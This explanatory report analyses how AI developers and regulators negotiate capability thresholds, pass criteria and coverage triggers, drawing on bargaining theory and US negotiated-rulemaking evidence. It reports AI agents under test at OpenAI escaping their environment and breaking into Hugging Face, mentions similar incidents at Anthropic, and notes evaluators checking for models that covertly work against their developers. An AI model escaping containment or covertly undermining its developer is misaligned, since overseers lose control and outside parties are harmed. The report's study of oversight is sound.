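# How AI Developers and Oversight Bodies Negotiate Capability Thresholds and Evaluation Criteria

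## Who negotiates limits on AI models, and what they settle

Limits on AI models are rules about when a company may train a model, release it or keep it running, and with what protections. They apply mainly to the most capable general-purpose systems, and exist because of fears about a few abilities, chiefly helping with biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and automating AI research. The companies that train and release these models (developers) negotiate the limits with regulators, government testing institutes and other public authorities (oversight bodies). The results are usually spread across a statute, a code of practice, a company policy and a testing agreement.

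### From a law to a safeguard

California's Senate Bill 53 requires every "large frontier developer", including OpenAI, to publish a safety framework that sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules. In its framework, OpenAI commits to holding back a dangerous model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. That phrase describes the permitted risk level, the amount of risk at or below which a model may be released. Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so OpenAI uses a capability threshold, a described ability, as a proxy. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then tests the model against a pass criterion, the result that counts as showing the model is below the threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs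 safeguards before release, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, restricted access or protection against theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes both the law and OpenAI's framework and compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025.

The parties can bargain over each link separately, and a concession on one can empty the others.

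| Link | What it fixes | How a party could loosen it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Which models the law, code or agreement applies to | Define the group so that the model falls outside it |
| Permitted risk level | How much risk is acceptable | Leave it as an adjective that each side reads its own way |
| Capability threshold | The ability that triggers safeguards or a halt | Count only help to an expert with a new weapon, and ignore help to a novice with a known one |
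| Pass criterion | The test result that clears a model | Raise the score that counts as reaching the threshold |
| Safeguards | The protections a capable model needs | Accept protections that no outsider has tried to break |

Suppose a developer and an oversight body agree on OpenAI's novice wording and then pick DualChem as their test. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI wrote with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. If the parties treat 60% as reaching the threshold, the best models need safeguards. If they write 70%, none of the thirty does, although the threshold reads exactly as before. (Both cut-offs are hypothetical.)

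The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared had capability thresholds, but only seven had a commitment to full elicitation. Those of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, had thresholds but no such commitment. Testers can also leave a safety margin between the result and the limit to allow for error and for improvement after the test. Because OpenAI's threshold refers to 2021, it measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. The same model would add less risk if the baseline were the tools of 2026, including chatbots.

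The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers fund, compares three bases for limits on AI models: training computation, risk and abilities. Regulators could limit training computation, which is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. They could set a maximum risk, as aviation authorities do with the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has almost none of the failure records that aviation has to work from. Abilities are easier to test than probabilities and indicate danger better than computation does. The Forum calls using abilities an effective compromise, though laboratory tests of ability don't account for who will use the model or for what.

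### The parties, and why they need each other

A developer controls the model and its training records and employs most of the people who understand them, while a public body has legal authority or, without it, influence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) explains why authority alone is not enough. Because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and stay hard to detect, regulators need to see how models are developed before they can know what to regulate.

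Three years later the European Commission still had that problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in November that both companies had filed the incident reports the law requires. But she said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Developers therefore know more than regulators, but the gap is smaller than it looks, and on some questions neither side has the answer.

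If talks fail, each party falls back on its outside option, meaning whatever it can get without an agreement. A developer in a country with no licensing law can release its model on its own terms. The Commission can investigate and impose a fine of up to 3% of annual sales, a figure that Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026) relays from Bloomberg.

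Legislators decide whether any of this is compulsory. California legislators did so in Senate Bill 53, and EU legislators did so in the AI Act. In the US Congress, bills that would require testing before release were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described them.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

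Two agencies do this work in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings, and its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement fear political editing of test results, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and influence. The second agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs signals intelligence. Its director decides which models count as covered under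 Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it is not a regulator, and whether it should become one is disputed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should not, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that independent overseers should go beyond evaluation and help set the thresholds. An episode in 2026 counts somewhat against relying on trust alone, because it suggests that voluntary access can depend on another country's government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in October by The Straits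 Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Outside evaluators are private organisations that developers invite in. OpenAI named four in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) lists their tasks. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions, and checks whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce searches for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds. These groups see source code, training data and unfinished models, which is more than most regulators can expect. But the developer grants this access and, as the Associated Press points out, can limit it or do without the evaluators.

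Academics, consumer and civil rights groups, and the people who would bear the harm are mostly absent from these negotiations. The NSA's criteria are classified and will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published its voluntary testing framework a month after finalising it. Secrecy is reasonable where publishing a test would teach attackers or let developers train to the answers, but this justifies withholding the test questions much more than the reasons for choosing a limit. The EU gives outsiders a formal role, though only an advisory one. In November, the Advisory Forum for the AI Act elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views,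 as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Four settings

Negotiators meet in four settings, which differ in what they can settle and in how firmly the result holds.

The first is the drafting of a law. Legislators, lobbied by developers and advocacy groups, decide which developers are covered, what duties those developers have and who may punish a breach. The result is binding, but often less so than it seems, because laws tend to leave out the numbers. The Tony Blair Institute recommends leaving thresholds, test metrics and reporting formats to competent, well-resourced authorities rather than putting them in primary legislation, because AI changes faster than parliaments legislate. California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them set the levels.

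Officials, developers and experts write much of the missing detail in a second setting, where they draft a code or technical standard together. They settle how to define a tier of risk, what to report and how to respond to an incident. The force of the text depends on the law behind it. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives signatories a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. American guidance usually has no such backing. In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, 2026). The agencies had received feedback from a task group of a consortium convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent.

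In voluntary testing agreements, a developer and a testing body settle when access begins, which version of the model the testers get, where they may run it and who sees the results. CAISI signed its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Access to these versions matters a good deal because, if a model refuses every dangerous question, testers learn little about what it could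 do once someone breaks the refusals. The agreements give the government knowledge but no veto, and the Congressional Research Service adds that the early ones provided no public transparency and left out other frontier companies.

Finally, a developer and a government may bargain over a single model that is finished or nearly finished. They settle when it will be released, who can use it first, which safeguards must work before release, and sometimes whether it stays available, as in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. An order backed by a statute binds the developer, but an informal assurance lasts only as long as both sides find it useful. The parties also have to return to anything they left vague in the other three settings, now with customers waiting for the product.

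### From Seoul to the arrangements of 2026

In May 2024 the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds.

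The companies chose the thresholds themselves. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, they were to do so with input from "trusted actors", including "as appropriate" the governments of the countries where they were headquartered. For most of the leading developers, that meant the US government. Companies were also to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and make it possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society.

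This was a sensible place to start because so few people outside the companies knew how to write a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that only three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before Seoul. Compliance was uneven. METR's list of published frameworks from December 2025, well after the deadline, includes ten of the signatories but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

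Governments had intended to set some of the limits themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) announced that governments meeting in Seoul had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed in France. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the OECD surveyed experts and consulted the public on the question. Meanwhile, the companies' own numbers and definitions became the ones used in practice.

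Models began to approach capability thresholds in 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning line for cyberattacks and might reach the full threshold within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals). Newman and colleagues called it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response. They pointed out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. The Anthropic case suggests that a self-imposed threshold can have real consequences, but outsiders had no way to contest the company's judgement, which is the stronger part of the complaint.

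By the end of 2026, companies still used their own thresholds, but alongside public rules that varied widely in strength. The EU had an enforceable law. The Commission had sent only requests for information by December, but was reportedly planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. California had its publication duty. Washington had testing agreements and the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have joined. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company "will aim" to meet by the same January date to review compliance.

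## How leverage and information decide where a limit settles

Two developers with equally dangerous models can end up with very different limits. The outcome depends largely on what each side would lose if talks broke down and on who knows more about the model. Economists have studied both factors for decades, mostly with utilities and drug companies in mind. US agencies have written some regulations by negotiation since the 1980s, so the theory can be checked against that record.

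### Preparing to negotiate

Before talks start, each side has to work out what it needs, which often differs from what it asks for. A developer that asks for a higher capability threshold may care most about its launch date. An oversight body that insists on a particular test may mainly want access to the unfinished model. The two sides can trade when they care about different things.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997), a study of negotiated regulation in the United States, describes a trade over a pollution limit. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power station near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over thirty days. The owners faced a bill of about $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, they settled on 90%, averaged over a full year. The environmental groups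 got the percentage they wanted, and the longer averaging period let the owners offset days of high emissions with days of low emissions. In an AI agreement, a developer might similarly accept a lower threshold in return for more time to install the safeguards.

Both sides at the Grand Canyon had a reason to talk because neither liked the EPA's own proposal, which was the likely result if they failed to agree. An honest estimate of what will happen without a deal is probably the most useful thing a negotiator can prepare. A developer would need to estimate what it would earn by releasing anyway, after counting lost government contracts and nervous customers, and an oversight body would need to judge which of its powers it would actually use.

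Deadlines matter because delay rarely hurts both sides equally. A developer that has announced a launch date loses money every week the launch is delayed, while an official whose minister has promised an agreement by a summit may sign terms the night before that they would otherwise reject.

Each side also has to decide what to reveal. The developer knows its test results, the cost of its safeguards and how close its competitors are. The oversight body may have classified intelligence about attackers, and it knows how much political backing it has. Withholding information can help a side in the negotiations, but the advantage may not last. One EPA official told Coglianese that during talks on leaks from chemical plants, he knew the industry was overlooking some issues with compressors. The industry noticed later, went to court and got the rule changed.

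### A simple bargaining model

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict where two bargainers will settle. Let s be the strictness of the limit, from 0 (no limit) to 1 (the strictest limit on offer). The developer gets V − cs, where V is what the model is worth to it with no limit and c is the cost of full strictness. The oversight body gets bs, where b is the value it places on full strictness. Without an agreement, the developer gets dD and the body gets dR. Nash's solution is the value of s that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing:

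(V − cs − dD) × (bs − dR)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives b(V − cs − dD) = c(bs − dR). Solving for s gives

s* = (V − dD)/(2c) + dR/(2b)

The developer will walk away from any limit stricter than (V − dD)/c, and the body will walk away from any limit looser than dR/b. The solution is the midpoint between these two values. If dR/b is greater than (V − dD)/c, no deal can satisfy both.

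Nash chose the product because he could show that no other rule meets four conditions: no other agreement would be better for both parties, identical parties get identical results, the units of measurement don't affect the result, and neither does removing options that nobody would have chosen.

Take b = c = 100 and a model worth 150 to its developer. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.)

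| Situation | V − dD | dR | Body's minimum | Developer's maximum | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can release without a deal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The body can suspend sales | 120 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The body can impose its own rule | 60 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

At first, the developer can release the model anyway and would lose only 60, from customers who wanted an official test. The body would get nothing, so the two sides settle at 0.3.

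Now suppose the legislature gives the body power to suspend sales (the Claude Fable 5 suspension is a real case). The developer's outside option falls from 90 to 30, so V − dD rises to 120 and the limit doubles to 0.6. The developer's maximum is now above 1, so it would accept even the strictest limit rather than have no deal. The limit still settles at 0.6 because the body would also lose something without an agreement.

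In the last row, the body has a better fallback. If talks fail, it can impose a rule of strictness 0.4, which is worth 40 to it. The developer would lose 40 by complying and another 20 to legal fees and delay, so it again stands to lose 60. They settle at 0.5 because both prefer a settlement to an imposed rule.

A power strengthens the body's position only to the extent that the developer expects the body to use it. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the body would suspend sales, the developer's expected outside option is 60, V − dD is 90 and the limit drops from 0.6 to 0.45. Cheaper safeguards raise the limit. Halving c in the first row raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves the developer exactly as well off as before. Public money spent on making safeguards cheaper may therefore achieve as much as a new legal power, with much less opposition. When dR is zero, the limit does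 not depend on b, so a body that values strictness twice as highly gets the same limit.

A common extension of the model accounts for deadlines by giving the more patient side more weight. If the oversight body is in a hurry and the developer has two-thirds of the weight, the limit in the first row falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

The model leaves out a good deal. It has no third parties, and the people whom an AI model might harm appear in it only if the oversight body speaks for them. The Grand Canyon agreement pleased everyone in the room, but five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the power station sued because they expected higher bills. (The court upheld the rule.)

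The model also covers a single deal, whereas developers return with new AI models every few months. A developer may accept a stricter limit today to keep the testers' goodwill, and an oversight body may refuse a lenient one because the next developer will cite it as a precedent. The model leaves out uncertainty too, though nobody knows b or c for an AI model with any precision. Parties who disagree about the danger may do better to agree on the consequences of each test result than to negotiate a single level of strictness. Finally, bs measures what the body values, and officials may value a signing ceremony, a larger budget or a future job in the industry more than public safety.

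### When the developer knows more

The formula also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate its costs. If the developer persuades the body that full strictness would cost 200 instead of the true 100, the limit in the first row falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the developer keeps 45 of the 60 at stake instead of 30.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied this problem in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). Their regulator can see what a firm spent but can't tell whether it is efficient by nature or has worked hard to save money. If the regulator pays a fixed price, the firm has every reason to economise, but an efficient firm makes a large profit at the public's expense. If the regulator reimburses costs, the firm makes no excess profit but has no reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a menu of contracts. An efficient firm picks the fixed price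 because it expects its costs to be lower, and an inefficient firm picks partial reimbursement. The regulator still has to leave the efficient firm some extra profit to find out which kind of firm it is.

An oversight body could offer developers a menu too. Suppose full safeguards cost 30. A developer may install them straight away, or submit the model to a tough government test that costs 10 in preparation and delay, and install them only if the model is found to be above the threshold. A developer that sees a 90% chance of passing expects to pay 13 by taking the test. One that sees a 20% chance expects to pay 34, so it installs the safeguards. The body can infer from this choice what the developer believes about its model, but only if the developer can't influence the test.

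A developer that designs the test can often gain from doing so, even if it reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows how large that gain can be. Suppose an oversight body clears a model only when it is at least 90% confident that the model is below the threshold, and that of every 100 models, 70 are below and 30 are above. With a perfect test, the body would clear 70. The developer can design a test that catches only 23 of the 30 models above the threshold. The body then clears 77 models, of which 70 (91%) are below the threshold, so its standard is met on average even though seven models above the threshold are released. If the body demands 95% confidence, the developer can get only three such models through.

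The body has to commit to the 95% in advance, though. Otherwise, once a test has brought its confidence to 91%, the body will be tempted to clear the model, and a developer that expects this will stop testing there. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this kind of commitment when evidence is also expensive. In their model, an "informer", such as a drug company, gathers evidence step by step at its own cost to persuade an evaluator. They compare arrangements in which one side or the other can commit, and judge each against what a single decision-maker would do to maximize the sum of both sides' payoffs. They find that when research is costly enough, society does best by giving the informer the authority to decide.

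This is a reasonable argument for letting developers certify their own models when tests are expensive and the stakes are modest. It is much weaker for the most capable models, because the sum includes only two parties, and harm to everyone else matters only as far as the evaluator takes it into account.

A developer can also run honest tests but report only some of the results. Henry and Ottaviani (2014), an earlier version of the paper, includes this possibility. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run because the testers chose poor prompts. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has an 83% chance of reporting a score below the threshold. The remedy is to require developers to register each test in advance and report every run.

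In theory, an oversight body can infer bad news from a developer's silence if it knows the developer has something to disclose. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a company can prove good news at no cost, a sceptical audience will assume the worst whenever the company says nothing, so the company ends up disclosing almost everything. The European Commission often didn't know that a developer had something to disclose, and it learned of some AI incidents from the press.

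*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. This includes legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, independent checks of developers' safety claims, and a system for reporting harm after release. These measures fit the theory well. If an employee can safely report that a test took place, the developer's silence about it becomes informative, and an evaluator with its own access doesn't depend on the developer's choice of test. Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest measure because it needs few technical staff, whereas an oversight body would need many to repeat a developer's tests.

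### Negotiated rules and the risk of capture

One way to draw on what developers know is to write the rules with them. The lawyer Peter Schuck suggested in 1979 that US agencies try structured bargaining, and Harter (1982) turned the idea into a procedure. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency convenes a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, normally with no more than 25 members. The committee tries to agree on a draft rule, which the agency then publishes for comment as usual. The agency may depart from what the committee agreed.

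Supporters expected three benefits. Companies would share technical knowledge that they would otherwise withhold for use in a lawsuit. Rules would appear sooner, because the parties would settle their disputes before publication. And people who had helped write a rule would be more likely to obey it and less likely to sue.

The case against negotiating limits with developers is that it risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, since industries want favourable regulation and can offer money and votes in return. Suppose a safety rule costs five developers $1 billion in total and saves each of 300 million people $10. The public gains three times what the companies lose, but each developer stands to lose $200 million, and few people will lobby over $10. Capture can happen without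 bribery, because an agency that gets most of its information from the companies may come to see the problem as they do. There are similar concerns about the companies' influence on the US federal framework for reviewing models and their access to the people who drafted the EU's code.

Laffont and Tirole also modelled capture in a 1991 paper, in which an agency learns something about a firm and can hide it from the legislature in return for favours. The legislature's best response is to reduce what the firm stands to gain from the agency's silence, even if this loses some efficiency. This conflicts with the argument from expertise, since a legislature that fears capture will take away the discretion it would otherwise give the agency to use its specialists' knowledge.

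Coglianese tested the promise that negotiated rulemaking would be faster and lead to fewer lawsuits. He searched the official register for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996 and found 67. Of these, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were unfinished, and 13 had been abandoned. In the same period agencies issued more than 47,000 final rules by all methods. Because the EPA had negotiated most often, he compared its 12 completed negotiated rules with its ordinary ones.

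| EPA rules | Negotiated | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to completion | 1,013 days (12 rules) | 1,108 days |
| Average with three unfinished negotiations included | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes |

An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, the source of the 1,108 days, had found that negotiation saved eleven months. But it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. The belief that negotiation would prevent lawsuits had equally weak support. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

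He also considered whether the EPA might have picked the hardest rules for negotiation. A third of the negotiated rules were "major", mostly because of their cost, compared with 29% of the significant rules in the earlier study, so the two groups were similar. Among major rules, petitioners challenged three of the four negotiated ones, compared with 57% of ordinary ones under the two statutes. Agencies had also been advised to negotiate only where success looked likely, which should have made negotiation look more effective than it was.

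Twelve rules are still too few for the study to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules faced the same 35% risk of a lawsuit as other significant rules, six or more of the twelve would end up in court about one time in five by chance. The study's result is much harder to reconcile with a 1993 White House review's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

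Harter disputed nearly all of this. According to *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000), he said that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as completed, and that negotiation had shortened EPA rulemaking by about 32%. He added that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research.

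Coglianese seems to have the stronger argument about dates. He counted from the day an agency announced a negotiation, which leaves out the preparation. For the four rules in the earlier study, this gave an average of 647 days, compared with the 778 days that Kerwin and Furlong had found in the agency's internal files. His method therefore made negotiation look faster than it was.

The point about lawsuits is harder to dismiss, because some companies did sue over things the committee had never discussed. But in the talks on wood furniture coatings, the committee agreed to include a list of chemicals "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had not taken part sued over that list. An asbestos industry group signed the committee's statement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule, partly because it didn't define a safe level of exposure. Developers and oversight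 bodies should expect similar challenges when they leave the permitted risk level undefined in order to reach agreement.

Freeman and Langbein think speed and lawsuits are the wrong measures. They draw on Kerwin and Langbein's (1995) interviews with about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and on a second round of interviews. First-round participants rated the final rules 2.1 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, and two-thirds thought they had influenced the result at least moderately. They named one another as their main source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA. In the second round, people who had negotiated rated the process and its results more highly than people who had gone through ordinary rulemaking.

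This is fairly good evidence that people learn from negotiation and come away more satisfied. It is weaker evidence on whether the rules were good for the public, since Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as acceptability to those who took part. Coglianese also pointed out that seven of the eight negotiations in the first round had succeeded, and that only six of the 101 people interviewed came from the one that failed. He also noted that the researchers had dropped a ninth, very contentious case because they couldn't find enough participants.

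Participants in both kinds of rulemaking named the EPA and big business as the most influential parties, and Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation makes capture no worse. That may be right, but participants could have given the same answers if business had captured both processes. The US procedure also had open meetings and a public comment period, which most agreements between AI developers and testing bodies lack, so the finding is weak evidence about capture in private talks.

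*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) takes a position between the two camps, finding that the complaints about time and lawsuits hold only in some cases. It argues that negotiation works best when an agency can easily identify who should take part, when those parties are likely to make concessions, and when ordinary rulemaking has stalled. Limits on AI models meet these conditions only partly. The leading developers are few and easy to name, but almost anyone could be at risk from a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

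Negotiation is also too slow for AI. The 35 negotiated rules took an average of 835 days, far longer than the gap between one leading model and the next. An oversight body could still negotiate a procedure for setting thresholds this way, but it would have to set the thresholds themselves much faster.

### Who sits at the table, and what stands behind them

The American law lets people apply to join the committee if they expect a rule to affect them significantly and think the committee doesn't represent them. In the EPA interviews, 65% of participants said all the relevant interests had taken part. But groups that can't prepare benefit less from a seat. Deciding whether to take part was hard for 42% of environmental representatives and 23% of business ones. Business participants often said they had all the information they needed, but no environmental representative said so. When information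 was missing, the most common explanation (31%) was that somebody had it and wouldn't share it. The EPA sometimes paid for research or consultants for poorer groups. Civil society groups need technical staff far more than an invitation to take part, so an AI oversight body could give them similar help.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that public interest groups see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The groups would then have the information and legal power to act if the regulator were captured. Because the groups could be captured too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. The obstacle for AI models is that some test results are secret. Giving the groups' representatives security clearance could partly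 solve this, but the representatives couldn't tell their own members what they had learned.

The book is better known for its enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't cooperate, and at the top can suspend or revoke its licence. When the firm reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures. Most firms never reach the top, but they behave better because it exists. In Nash's model, the top of the pyramid lowers dD, while starting with persuasion preserves the cooperation that gives the regulator its information. The EU has something like this, with requests for information near the bottom and fines well above them. A testing centre that relies on voluntary agreements can use only persuasion.

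Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that a firm write its own rules, which the regulator would then approve and enforce. California requires firms to write and publish their own rules but does not require a regulator to approve them.

The pyramid has two weaknesses when applied to AI models. It depends on the regulator learning from small breaches before a large one happens, but the first serious breach by a very capable model might be the large one. And if government departments depend on the model, switching it off would hurt them too, so the developer may doubt that anyone would do it.

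## Deciding which models are covered

A developer whose model falls outside a law's definition of a covered model has no need to argue about the rest of the law, so that definition is usually one of the first things the parties dispute.

Most laws set their scope with a trigger, a fixed value of some quantity above which extra duties apply. The quantity can be the computation used in training, the cost of training, the developer's revenue or the model's measured ability. Alternatively, an official can designate models one by one. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but nobody can measure ability until there is a model to test. A rule about how to train a model therefore can't depend on a test of the finished model.

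### What each trigger catches

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It became the usual criterion for coverage because developers budget for it in advance, there are accepted ways to calculate it, and the companies that run data centres can check it. Toner and Fist, who held workshops on the question in 2023 with technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI staff, add that it correlates well with ability among models of the same type and automatically excludes small firms.

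A rough calculation shows why it spares them. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that and pays $2 an hour for each chip, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, and 10^26 cost about $140 million.

Developers can get around a compute trigger in several ways. Toner and Fist compare the trigger to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which people avoid by splitting large payments into small ones. A developer could likewise stop a training run just below the line and resume it later. California's law closes that gap by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, is harder to account for. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, adds that training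 that takes little compute at the end of the process can change what a model can do without pushing it over the line. The compute a model uses to answer questions doesn't count as training, although it can greatly improve the answers.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. Small models that have become dangerous will then fall below the threshold, while more and more ordinary models will exceed it because training budgets keep growing.

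Training cost is a similar measure to compute, but it also depends on the price of chips. If computation became half as expensive, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, though the model would be no less capable. A company that owns its chips can also charge itself a low price for using them, unless the law specifies a market price.

Revenue is easy to audit and shows which companies can afford to comply, but it reveals almost nothing about the model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a very influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ few people compared with other big businesses. A size test can also catch a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Revenue tests are also slow to catch fast-growing companies. A company that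 sells little in 2026 and $5 billion of services in 2027 would not count as large until 2028 if the test used the previous year's revenue. Revenue tests therefore favour young companies, even very rich ones. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

Measured ability is the criterion most closely tied to the danger, but the result depends on elicitation and on which abilities the testers choose, so a developer benefits if its model's strengths lie outside the test. The parties must also decide whether the threshold moves as the cutting edge advances. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models small but eventually stops covering old models that are still dangerous. Those models stay covered under a fixed threshold, but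 in time so does most of the industry. Toner and Fist prefer the moving threshold because they mainly want governments to see what is new.

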